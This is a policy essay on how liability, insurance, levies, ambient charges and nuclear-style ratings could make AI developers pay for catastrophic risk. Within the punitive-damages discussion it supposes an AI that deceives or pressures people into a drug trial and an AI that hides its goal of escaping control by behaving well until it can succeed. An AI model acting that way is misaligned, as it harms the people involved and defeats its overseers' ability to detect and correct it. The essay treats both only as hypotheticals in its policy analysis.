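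Allocating shares by current contribution to risk gives the riskiest developer the most. It would also reward developers for being dangerous before the scheme began, if they knew which year's figures the government would use. Equal shares favour the safer developer, but companies could split up to get more shares.

The government could prevent both by giving each existing developer a fixed number of shares, based on a past year. New developers would then have to buy shares from their rivals, who might refuse to sell. The contribution levy had the opposite flaw, since an average newcomer could join without paying anything.

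An auction treats newcomers and existing developers alike and raises money for the public. It would be close to a tax whose rate adjusted until total risk met the limit, and developers would resist it for the same reason they would resist a tax. It would also favour the developer with the most money, which may not be the safest.

Changing the shares later is risky too. If the government gave developers more shares as their activity grew, it would repeat the flaw in China's carbon market, where permits rise with output. If it gave more shares to safer developers, it would reward low risk rates much as a relative levy does, and the fixed number of shares would still keep total risk from growing. But the reward would depend on how much rivals wanted the shares, and a safe developer that was short of money might sell them to the rival most determined to race.

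## Does liability make developers pay for the level of risk?

A tax or a cap requires a government to estimate risk before anything goes wrong. Liability avoids this, because courts act only after an AI system has harmed someone. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a state report about AI, calls a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. It argues that liability can do for AI what a carbon price does for the climate.

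In principle it can. If a developer adds 0.8 percentage points of hazard a year and a catastrophe would cost other people $1 trillion, it expects to pay about $8 billion a year in damages, the same as it would owe under the plain tax. But this works only if courts make the developer pay for all the harm it causes and the developer has the money.

### Paying for harm, or only for carelessness

Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care the court requires. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create.

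In Shavell's example of drivers and pedestrians, a careful driver owes nothing after an accident under negligence, so he has no reason to think about pedestrians when he decides how far to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause. Likewise, careful taxi companies under negligence leave the cost of accidents out of their fares, so customers take too many rides.

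Suppose developer Y can lower its risk rate from 1.6 to 0.8 percent by buying safeguards for $1 billion per unit of activity. These safeguards prevent $8 billion of expected harm, so a court would count them as due care. Y already has one unit of activity and could earn $5 billion by adding another. For now, assume that Y can pay any damages in full.

| Cost of the second unit | Negligence | Strict liability |
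|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $1bn | $1bn |
| Expected damages | $0 | $8bn |
| Y's expected gain or loss | gains $4bn | loses $4bn |

Y buys the safeguards under either rule, but only strict liability stops it from adding a unit that does more harm than good. In general, under negligence, a careful developer expands until another unit earns no more than the safeguards cost. Under strict liability, the unit's earnings must also cover its expected harm.

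Negligence therefore has the same gap as the rate levy, which charges an average developer nothing for growing. Negligence is better in one respect, because it doesn't pay the safest developer to grow.

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding the development of advanced AI to the list. One obstacle is that courts usually require an activity to be dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and also to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) considers the second requirement a mistake. It would be a particular problem for AI, because developers could escape strict liability once their systems were widely used, which is also when total activity would be highest.

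### When everyone else sets the standard

According to Weil, current American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they leave out a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a company does all the usual testing before a release and someone then gets around the safeguards to run a huge scam, the company will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. Similarly, after a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

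Courts that rely on established precautions to judge negligence end up comparing a developer with its peers. If X, Y and Z all test their models for a month before release, a developer that cuts this to a week looks careless, but a week looks normal once all three make the same cut.

In 2024, Anthropic suggested a similar standard in a letter to California lawmakers. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if the company's safety plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and this contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that the best practices known may not be good enough, in which case the responsible choice may be to wait. The Future of Life Institute's grades support his objection, since the highest-ranked company got only a C+.

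Courts can find an industry's customary precautions inadequate. In *The T. J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear a weather warning, but few tug companies supplied them. The court still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

A judge could easily see what a cheap radio would have done, but would find it much harder to tell whether another month of testing would have prevented an AI disaster. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that under negligence a court must work out how much care was worth taking, whereas under strict liability it needs to know only the harm. Judges who can't work out how much care was worth taking with AI will probably fall back on industry custom.

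A developer that can't predict what a court will require may also take more care than the law demands. And if courts sometimes find careful developers negligent by mistake, those developers will pay for some of the harm that comes with growth. But it would be odd to rely on judicial mistakes to restrain the AI industry.

### Proving whose model did it

Suppose an attacker uses one of three chatbots to plan an attack and nobody can tell which. The developers, X, Y and Z, contribute 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 points to the summed hazard, so their chances of being responsible are 42%, 33% and 25%. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50%, so none of the three would pay.

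Some courts have instead divided damages according to each defendant's probability of having caused the harm. Shavell shows that this restores the right incentives, because each firm expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes. But courts often use market share as a rough guide to probability. X, Y and Z would then each pay a third, and Y would save only $0.67 billion, instead of $2 billion, by cutting its risk rate from 0.8 to 0.6 percent.

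Splitting the damages also weakens strict liability when two developers' systems cause a disaster together, because each developer pays for only part of the harm even though either might have prevented all of it. Negligence works better here because if only one developer was careless, it owes the full amount.

Some contributions to risk are too indirect for either rule to cover. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a lab whose advances push its rivals to move faster and take less care. If a rival's system then causes a disaster, the victims couldn't realistically sue the first lab.

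### One percent of the loss

A developer can't pay more than it owns. If it has $100 billion of assets and causes $10 trillion of harm, it can pay only 1% of the loss. Raising the probability of that harm by one percentage point would cost other people an expected $100 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $1 billion more in damages. If its next model could do twice as much harm, it would still expect to pay $1 billion for the same increase in probability.

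Liability may add even less than this. A catastrophe might destroy the developer's business anyway, and then a court would be taking money the developer had already lost. In Gan's model of the race, a catastrophe destroys the future value of every developer, so ordinary liability wouldn't slow the race at all.

When a developer has limited assets, a negligence rule can encourage care better than strict liability. Suppose developer Y has $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost other people $1 trillion.

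| Y's expected cost per unit of activity | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.6bn | $1.8bn |
| Negligence | $1.6bn | $1.0bn |

Under strict liability, Y skips the safeguards because they cost $1 billion and reduce its expected damages by only $0.8 billion. Under negligence, the safeguards are worth buying because they free Y from liability altogether. Shavell shows that negligence keeps this advantage until the firm's assets fall too far below the harm. In this example, Y would skip the safeguards under both rules if its assets were below about $62 billion.

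A tax can charge a firm for risk even if the firm couldn't pay for a disaster. Shavell's example is a polluter with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. It couldn't pay the $1 million, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. A developer with $100 billion could likewise pay a $10 billion tax for raising the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. But the government would need to estimate the risk in advance, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

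The worst disasters leave nobody to sue or no working courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. If he is right, ordinary liability doesn't make developers pay for most of the expected harm.

### Damages for a near miss

Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients could sue for their injuries. Weil would also let them collect *punitive damages*, a payment beyond their losses, because a system that would do this might have done something far worse.

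Punitive damages could be very large. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil considers a system that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, without counting future generations. The developer would owe $81 billion in punitive damages, spread across all the smaller cases related to these risks.

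Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total expected harm that developers could compensate. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the larger danger, and EA is its average across all such injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the larger danger, and 0.2 if they reduce that danger by only 10%.

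Suppose half the losses in the drug trial come from deception, with a score of 1, and half from ordinary dosing errors, with a score of 0.2. The deceived patients would receive five-sixths of the punitive damages. This gives the developer more reason to prevent deception than dosing errors.

The punitive damages must also make up for the cases in which no smaller harm comes first as a warning. Suppose a system creates $1 billion of uninsurable expected harm and has a one in ten chance of causing $100 million of injuries first. The expected injuries are $10 million. If the injuries happen, the formula sets punitive damages at $10 billion, so before release the developer expects to pay $1 billion, which matches the uninsurable expected harm. Weil suggests, however, that courts could estimate the expected injuries (CT) from the harm the system has actually done. That estimate would be $100 million,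 which would reduce the punitive damages to $1 billion. Before release, the developer would then expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the right amount.

### Will there be enough warnings?

Punitive damages can't exceed what a developer and its insurers can pay. Weil calculates that these damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

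He told AXRP that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper assumes $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. Charging developers for that in full would require 80,000 warnings for every extinction if they could pay $1 trillion each time, or eight million if they could pay $10 billion.

The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. An AI system with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. Weil recognises this and says that if warnings look unlikely, governments may need to require approval before AI systems are released, as they do for medicines.

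Developers might also prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. Under the formula, a company that makes small accidents rarer doesn't owe less in punitive damages unless it also reduces the larger risk. But if it prevents every small accident, nobody can sue it and it owes nothing. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could encourage this and would respond by giving heavy weight to how closely each injury is connected with the catastrophe. That would help a court choose among the cases it hears, but not when there are no cases.

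Juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil argues that the estimates needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This is a good argument when developers can pay every award. But suppose the right award is $80 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $8 billion or $152 billion. The average award is right, but a developer worth $100 billion can't pay the larger one in full, so it expects to pay only $54 billion.

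American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's losses. In the example with $100 million of injuries, the punitive damages would be a hundred times the losses.

If Weil's scheme did work, developers would pay for their level of activity as well as for carelessness. A developer that used the same risky system twice as much would create about twice as much uninsurable harm and owe about twice as much.

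### Making someone else stand behind the developer

Few developers would choose to insure themselves against a catastrophe. A developer with $100 billion has little reason to buy $1 trillion of cover, because nine-tenths of the premium would go toward covering losses it could never pay itself. A government could make insurance compulsory. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk, Weil's plan includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

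An insurer that had promised to pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe would charge Y about $8 billion a year, plus its costs. Y would pay this whether or not a catastrophe happened, and would pay more if it grew or became less careful. Insurers also have a reason to care about the absolute level of risk, because if they knew only how developers compare, they might charge everyone too little and go bankrupt.

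All of this assumes that insurers can judge how careful a developer is. Shavell shows that if they can't, compulsory insurance can make things worse, because a careless developer pays the same premium as a careful one and no longer risks its own money. Banning insurance might then be better. Insurers also cover only what a developer legally owes, so Weil and Arnold warn that insurance will do little unless the law holds developers liable. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer's premium could be tiny even if its systems might do great harm.

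*Catastrophe bonds* could raise money from investors instead. These bonds already help to pay for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

1. Investors put money into a separate fund.
2. The developer pays them a high yearly return, which is lower if an independent index rates it as safer.
3. If a defined AI disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

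The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund each year and want a return of 10–14%. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350–500 million, which is at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would still be less than 1% of that loss.

The bond's terms determine which risks a developer pays for. If the fund pays out only for disasters caused by Y, Y's cost depends mainly on its own risk. If it pays out when industry-wide losses pass a set level, investors will charge Y more whenever total risk rises. AI Frontiers warns that the second version could weaken each developer's incentive to be safe, because all developers share the cost of one developer's failure. It suggests using the safety index to restore some of that incentive.

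The price of an industry-wide bond would also provide a public estimate of the danger. If the losses investors expected rose from 2% to 4% a year, the same cover would cost about twice as much. But investors would have no reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction, because they would lose everything in that case whether or not they had bought the bond.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that the rest of the industry pay when a developer can't. The proposal is based on the state associations that make insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is.

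Suppose X causes $240 billion of damage but has only $100 billion to pay for it. Y and Z must cover the other $140 billion. If they split it in proportion to their risk rates of 0.8% and 0.6%, Y owes $80 billion and Z owes $60 billion. If X has a 1% chance of such a disaster each year, Y's expected cost from it is $0.8 billion a year.

Under shared liability, if X became twice as dangerous, Y's expected cost would double to $1.6 billion. Under the rate levy, Y would start to receive $3.3 billion, because X had made the average worse. Y therefore has a reason to share a useful safety technique under shared liability, but to keep it secret under the levy. Friedman expects developers to share such techniques, agree on safety practices and audits, and perhaps set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate without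 fear of prosecution.

Rivals may still do too little. If Y could reduce X's yearly hazard by 0.1 points, it would save $80 million in expected payments but prevent $240 million of expected harm. Z would also benefit without paying for any of the work. And Y can't force X to accept an audit, especially if X thinks it is about to win the race.

X might also become more reckless if it knew that others would pay. Friedman's main answer is that they would pay only after X had lost everything, so X would have as much to lose as before. But he worries about bankrupting a company that is close to an important safety discovery, so he considers letting others pay sooner. As a safeguard, their payments could be treated as loans that X must repay.

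The formula for dividing the bill may be a bigger problem. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure activity, so Y would owe a larger share if it grew, but better safeguards wouldn't reduce that share. This is almost the reverse of the rate levy.

Shared liability also can't cover the largest losses. Together, X, Y and Z have $300 billion, which is 3% of a $10 trillion loss. They might have less after a disaster, since AI companies' share prices would probably collapse. Friedman adds that the scheme depends on the underlying law. If courts rarely found developers liable, the others would have little to pay. Under negligence, for instance, a careful developer that caused a disaster would owe nothing, and neither would its rivals.

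American nuclear operators already share liability in a similar way under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to a fixed maximum per reactor. A company with more reactors therefore owes more, but the maximum is the same for safe and dangerous reactors. The law also caps the industry's total liability, so operators pay nothing for damage above the cap. Weil thinks a cap like this makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

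### When a careful developer's bill goes up

The table shows what would happen to Y's expected payments if Y took due care throughout. Strict liability applies in every row except the first.

| | Y doubles its activity | X becomes twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | no change | no change |
| Strict liability | rise | no change |
| Punitive damages for near misses | rise | no change |
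| Compulsory insurance | rise | no change |
| Industry-wide catastrophe bond | rise | rise |
| Shared residual liability | rise | rise |

Negligence liability depends only on a developer's conduct. Under the other five, developers would pay more if the whole industry grew, because each would pay for its own growth. Only the last two would also charge Y for danger from somebody else, and neither involves enough money to cover a very large catastrophe.

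None of these liability proposals limits total risk, since developers can keep growing as long as they earn more than they expect to pay. If the growing risk is extinction, only Weil's punitive damages would make developers pay for it, and only if smaller accidents happened first.

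## Can a relative levy be made to respond to total risk?

When every developer grows, total risk rises, but under a relative levy the industry as a whole still pays nothing. A government could keep the comparison between developers and add a component that responds to total risk.

The table applies five such designs to the second year of the earlier example. X, Y and Z have risk rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 percent and four units of activity each. Their hazards sum to 4.8 percent, twice the previous year's total. Suppose the government wants to hold the sum at 2.4 percent and charges $10 billion per percentage point of hazard.

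| | X | Y | Z | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate levy | pays $4bn | 0 | receives $4bn | 0 |
| Benchmark set from a target | pays $12bn | pays $8bn | pays $4bn | collects $24bn |
| Price that rises with total risk | pays $8bn | 0 | receives $8bn | 0 |
| Rebates withheld above a limit | pays $4bn | 0 | 0 | keeps $4bn |
| Rebates only below a risk rate of 0.35% | pays $4bn | 0 | receives $4bn | 0 |
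| Charge on the industry's total | pays $24bn | pays $24bn | pays $24bn | collects $72bn |

### A benchmark that tightens as the industry grows

The government could replace the average risk rate with a benchmark calculated from its target. Dividing 2.4 percent by the industry's twelve units of activity gives 0.2 percent. Even Z is above this, so X pays 1.2t, Y pays 0.8t and Z pays 0.4t, where t is the price of hazard. Together they pay 2.4t, which is the price times the excess over the target:

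net revenue = t × (H − target)

X still pays $8 billion more than Z, as it would under the rate levy. The reward for better safeguards is stronger, because a developer that lowers its risk rate doesn't move the benchmark and so keeps the whole saving instead of two-thirds of it.

The levy discourages growth less than a plain tax would. If Y adds a fifth unit, it adds 0.4 points of hazard. A plain tax would raise Y's bill by $4 billion, but the levy raises it by only about $2.8 billion, because the target works like a fixed allowance that developers share according to their activity, and Y's share grows. X and Z each pay about $0.6 billion more, although neither has changed. Y could also increase its share by running harmless tasks on a small model.

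Fixed allowances would solve this. If each developer got 0.8 points free, this year's bills would be the same, but Y's fifth unit would cost it the full $4 billion. Y's bill would then depend only on its own contribution, so the levy would no longer be relative and would become a plain tax with an exemption.

The government also has to decide when to set an activity-based benchmark. If it set the benchmark in advance and expected six units of activity instead of twelve, the benchmark would be 0.4 percent, and the payments would cancel out even though hazard had doubled. If it waited until the end of the year, developers would have to plan without knowing the benchmark.

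Developers pay more if total risk exceeds the target, but the levy doesn't stop them from exceeding it. Adding a target also removes much of the levy's political appeal. Developer Z has halved its risk rate since the first year, yet it goes from receiving $2 billion to paying $4 billion. And if total risk fell below the target, the government would have to pay the industry.

### A higher price when total risk rises

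A government that doesn't know how large a levy it needs could start low and raise the price until hazard meets the target. Suppose the price rises in proportion to total hazard, from $10 billion a point when total hazard is 2.4 percent to $20 billion a point when it is 4.8 percent.

Raising the price does little to improve the rate levy. Y has the average risk rate, so it pays nothing at any price. Z's rebate is now $8 billion, four times what it was in the first year, when the industry was half as dangerous. The higher price gives developers more reason to lower their risk rates, but it also gives the safest one more reason to grow, because its rebate increases.

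The contribution levy responds better to total risk. Y would pay about $2.7 billion for a fifth unit of activity if the price were fixed at $10 billion, and $5.8 billion with the rising price. But the industry as a whole would still pay nothing, however far it missed the target.

Z would also gain more from a rival's carelessness, so it would have even less reason to share a safety technique with X. If X added another 0.3 points of hazard, Z's rebate would increase from $8 billion to $10.6 billion, because both the average contribution and the price would rise.

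Raising the price of pollution in steps works for a river because officials can test the water after each increase. With AI, they would have only estimates of the risk, and a catastrophe might happen before the second increase.

### Taking away the safest developer's rebate

The government could instead withhold rebates whenever the total exceeded a limit. In the example, X would still pay its usual $4 billion, so the only developer worse off would be Z, the safest one, which would get no rebate.

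Even if Z eliminated all its own hazard, X and Y together would still add 3.6 points, well over the limit. The levy would therefore stop rewarding Z for becoming safer just when total risk was highest, and X would have no extra reason to limit its own hazard. If the total were just below the limit, X could even make Z lose its whole rebate by adding a little hazard.

Segerson and Wu (2006) give some reason to think that withholding money can work. They study polluters who act voluntarily under the threat of a tax on the group's pollution, and find that their results also hold if the threat is a cut in subsidies. But a subsidy cut threatens every recipient, whereas under a relative levy the most dangerous developers have no rebate to lose.

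Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its members in the American nuclear industry, can suspend payouts to its members and charge each of them an extra premium of up to ten times the annual one, according to AM Best, which rates insurers' finances. It has never charged the extra premium. These powers protect the insurer's finances after large losses and don't depend on estimates of risk. A similar extra charge on every AI developer would at least mean that X could lose money if total risk passed the limit. The government would still need to know when that had happened, and a small error in estimating the total near the limit could determine whether developers owed billions of dollars.

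### Paying only developers that are safe enough

A relative levy can reward the safest developer even when every developer is unsafe. To prevent this, the government could pay rebates only to developers with a risk rate below 0.35 percent. Z would qualify this year at 0.3 percent. In the first year Z's rate was 0.6 percent, so the government would have kept X's $2 billion.

This doesn't limit total risk. If Z grew tenfold at the same risk rate, it would add 12 points of hazard by itself, but it would still qualify, and its rebate would rise from $4 billion to $10 billion.

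A limit on contributions would be stricter. If Z could add no more than one point of hazard to qualify for a rebate, it would have to cut its activity from 4 units to 3.3. Its rebate would then be about $3.5 billion. But ten developers could each add one point and all qualify.

A sharp cut-off also means that a small difference in measurement can decide a large sum. With the limit on risk rates, Z would get nothing if assessors put its rate at 0.36 percent and about $2.9 billion if they put it at 0.34 percent, so it would have a strong reason to influence the test. X is so far above the limit that it might not try to reach it.

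A developer that misses the threshold loses only its rebate. To stop it from operating, the government would also have to make the threshold a legal requirement.

### Making everyone pay for the total

The last design comes from farming. Officials can measure the pollution in a river but often can't tell how much came from each farm. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1988, proposed charging every farm for the pollution in the river as a whole:

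payment = t × (x − target), plus a fixed penalty k if x is above the target

Here x is the measured pollution. Economists call this an *ambient charge*. A government can use either part alone or both together. For AI, x would be total hazard.

The table's last row uses only the first part. Each developer pays for the entire excess of 2.4 points, so each owes $24 billion. If Z adds a unit of activity, total hazard rises by 0.3 points and Z's bill rises by $3 billion, the same as under a plain tax. If the developers split one charge three ways, Z would pay only $1 billion for that unit, and X and Y would pay the rest. Segerson avoids this free riding by letting the combined payments exceed the harm. Holmstrom had found that kind of imbalance necessary to prevent free riding in teams.

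The charge gives developers a reason to help one another. If Y taught X a technique that removed 0.4 points of hazard, each of the three would save $4 billion. Shared residual liability creates a similar incentive, but an ambient charge applies even if no disaster has occurred.

It is very hard on careful developers, though. Z owes as much as X, and would still owe $12 billion if it eliminated its own hazard. A small start-up would also owe $24 billion, unless the government exempted it or set its charge separately. X and Y could halve their combined bill by merging, which would leave the industry with fewer developers.

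Segerson acknowledges that neither the tax nor the penalty alone rewards polluters who do more than their share. She suggests combining them, with a different tax and penalty for each polluter. The regulator could then favour those who do more and still give everyone the right incentive. To set these amounts, it would need to estimate the damage and each polluter's costs and effect on total pollution.

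A fixed penalty for missing the target might have to be very large. Suppose the last safety measure worth taking would cost Y $1 billion and raise the chance of meeting the target by five percentage points. The penalty would have to be at least $20 billion for Y to have a financial reason to take it. If total risk were so far above the target that Y couldn't affect whether the target was met, the penalty would give Y no reason to act.

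The levy could also be expensive for the government if developers beat the target. If hazard fell to 2.0 points, the government would pay each developer $4 billion, or $12 billion in total, for a reduction worth $4 billion at the price it sets on hazard. Segerson warns that these subsidies could far exceed the benefits.

### What happens when polluters can talk

Researchers have tested ambient charges in laboratory experiments where participants played polluters. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), participants kept emissions close to the best level for society when they couldn't communicate, and considerably below it when they could.

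If X, Y and Z made decisions together, removing one point of hazard would save them $30 billion instead of $10 billion, so they would pay for safety measures that cost more than they were worth. Collusion can thus make developers too cautious under an ambient charge, whereas in a safety contest it makes them reduce their safety efforts. Too much caution is probably the better mistake when the harm is a catastrophe.

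The government could correct for this by lowering the charge. An average Pigouvian tax, for example, divides the ambient charge by the number of firms, so each developer would owe $8 billion instead of $24 billion. Sarr (2021) describes an experiment in which participants who could talk freely kept emissions close to the best level under this lower tax. But the tax depends on cooperation, because a developer acting alone would pay for only a third of the hazard it added.

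*Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006) found that communication also improved the performance of fixed fines. Another experiment, reported in *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms*, found that the mix of large and small firms significantly affected how groups behaved, although earlier theory predicted that size wouldn't matter. This makes the results harder to apply to AI, where developers differ greatly in size. Laboratory participants also weren't racing for a prize worth more than the charge.

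Millock and Salanie list three assumptions behind the theory of these charges: officials can observe total pollution, polluters act independently, and polluters don't mind financial risk. The third assumption probably fails for a developer that might owe $24 billion because of its rivals.

The first assumption is the most serious problem. Segerson designed her charge for cases in which the total is easier to measure than each polluter's share. With AI, the total is harder to measure, since testers can compare models but nobody can measure total hazard directly. Officials could add up estimates for every developer, but they could then charge each developer for its own contribution instead.

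The charge might instead depend on a count of incidents, such as serious cyberattacks in which the attackers are known to have used AI. Investigators wouldn't need to identify the model. However, developers would have a reason to hide incidents, and the count might be a poor measure of dangers that have never caused one.

### When every estimate is too low

Suppose assessors rank X, Y and Z correctly but estimate every risk rate at a quarter of its true value. They would think total hazard is 1.2 percent when it is really 4.8 percent.

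| | With correct estimates | With estimates four times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Rank prize | Z wins | Z wins |
| Ordinary rate levy | X pays $4bn, Z receives it | X pays $1bn, Z receives it |
| Benchmark set from a target | government collects $24bn | government pays out $12bn |
| Price that rises with total risk | X pays $8bn, Z receives it | X pays $0.5bn, Z receives it |
| Rebates withheld above a limit | Z receives nothing | Z receives $1bn |
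| Rebates only below a risk rate of 0.35% | only Z is below the limit | all three are below the limit |
| Charge on the industry's total | government collects $72bn | government pays out $36bn |

The error makes the ordinary levy too small, but money still flows from the riskier developer to the safer one. With a target benchmark or an ambient charge, the same error gives an industry at twice its limit a large subsidy instead of a large tax. Both of these designs, as well as the rising price and the withheld rebates, need an estimate of total hazard, which comparing developers was supposed to make unnecessary.

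A threshold for rebates requires an absolute estimate of each developer's risk, but nobody has to add the estimates up or work out how much the risks overlap. Officials could also base the threshold on something easier to check, such as whether a model has particular safeguards. It is therefore the easiest of the five to run, though it does the least to limit total risk.

A government could make the other designs less demanding by aiming to keep hazard at or below last year's level. If testers found the same rate of failures as last year and activity had doubled, they could conclude that hazard had doubled without knowing its size. But this assumes that each failure is as dangerous as before, which may not be true of more capable models. Last year's level may also have been too high to use as a target.

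### How nuclear power combines ratings with rules

American nuclear power comes closest to combining peer comparison with fixed limits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets and enforces safety rules.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's system in 2011, when it was considering a similar one for oil companies. INPO inspected every site about every two years, using teams that included staff from other companies' plants. It graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a private meeting once a year, INPO's president told the chief executives of all 26 operating companies every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why at that meeting.

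Sites with top grades also paid lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. According to *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC published in May 2026, INPO's evaluations still affect insurance rates. These premiums are like a levy in some ways, but the insurance covers the owner's losses, such as damage to the plant, rather than harm to the public.

INPO scores plants against its own standards, which often go beyond the NRC's rules, rather than ranking them against each other. Most plants can therefore do well at the same time. In 2011 about 40% of grades were 1s, the best grade, and another 40–50% were 2s. The NRC's assessments work similarly. Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025) reports that 85 of 94 US reactors were in the top category for 2024. By contrast, Medicare's safety penalty always falls on the worst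 quarter of hospitals.

The binding rules matter when peer pressure fails. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

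INPO can also suspend a company's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) said that the institute had never needed to, but that a suspended company would have more trouble getting insurance.

Plants have become much safer by several measures. INPO reported that a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most had none by 2007. The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, so the improvement doesn't prove that ratings work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both bodies for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

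The nuclear system also doesn't limit total risk. Its rules apply to each plant, so twice as many equally safe reactors would mean twice the expected number of accidents. The country had 104 reactors when the oil spill commission reported and 94 in early 2025, so the system hasn't recently faced the kind of growth that AI developers expect.

Nuclear companies have unusual reasons to help one another. An accident at one plant could damage the whole industry, so executives lend staff to struggling competitors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tells members not to use its information for competitive advantage, and it keeps plants' results confidential so that staff will speak openly. AI developers might also suffer from a rival's accident, but they have more to gain by getting ahead. Confidential grades would also make it harder for the public to tell whether the AI industry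 was becoming more dangerous.

The oil spill commission insisted that self-policing could only supplement government oversight. It pointed to a voluntary American programme that began in 2004 and let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the securities regulator ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed," after banks had failed to foresee their losses from falling house prices.

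Government oversight of nuclear power may be weakening. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that the NRC has proposed cutting its annual inspection hours by 40%, although the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. One NRC employee told her that the agency's inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed rewriting many of its rules on licensing and safety oversight, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Its chairman said the aim was to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up the safe construction of reactors.
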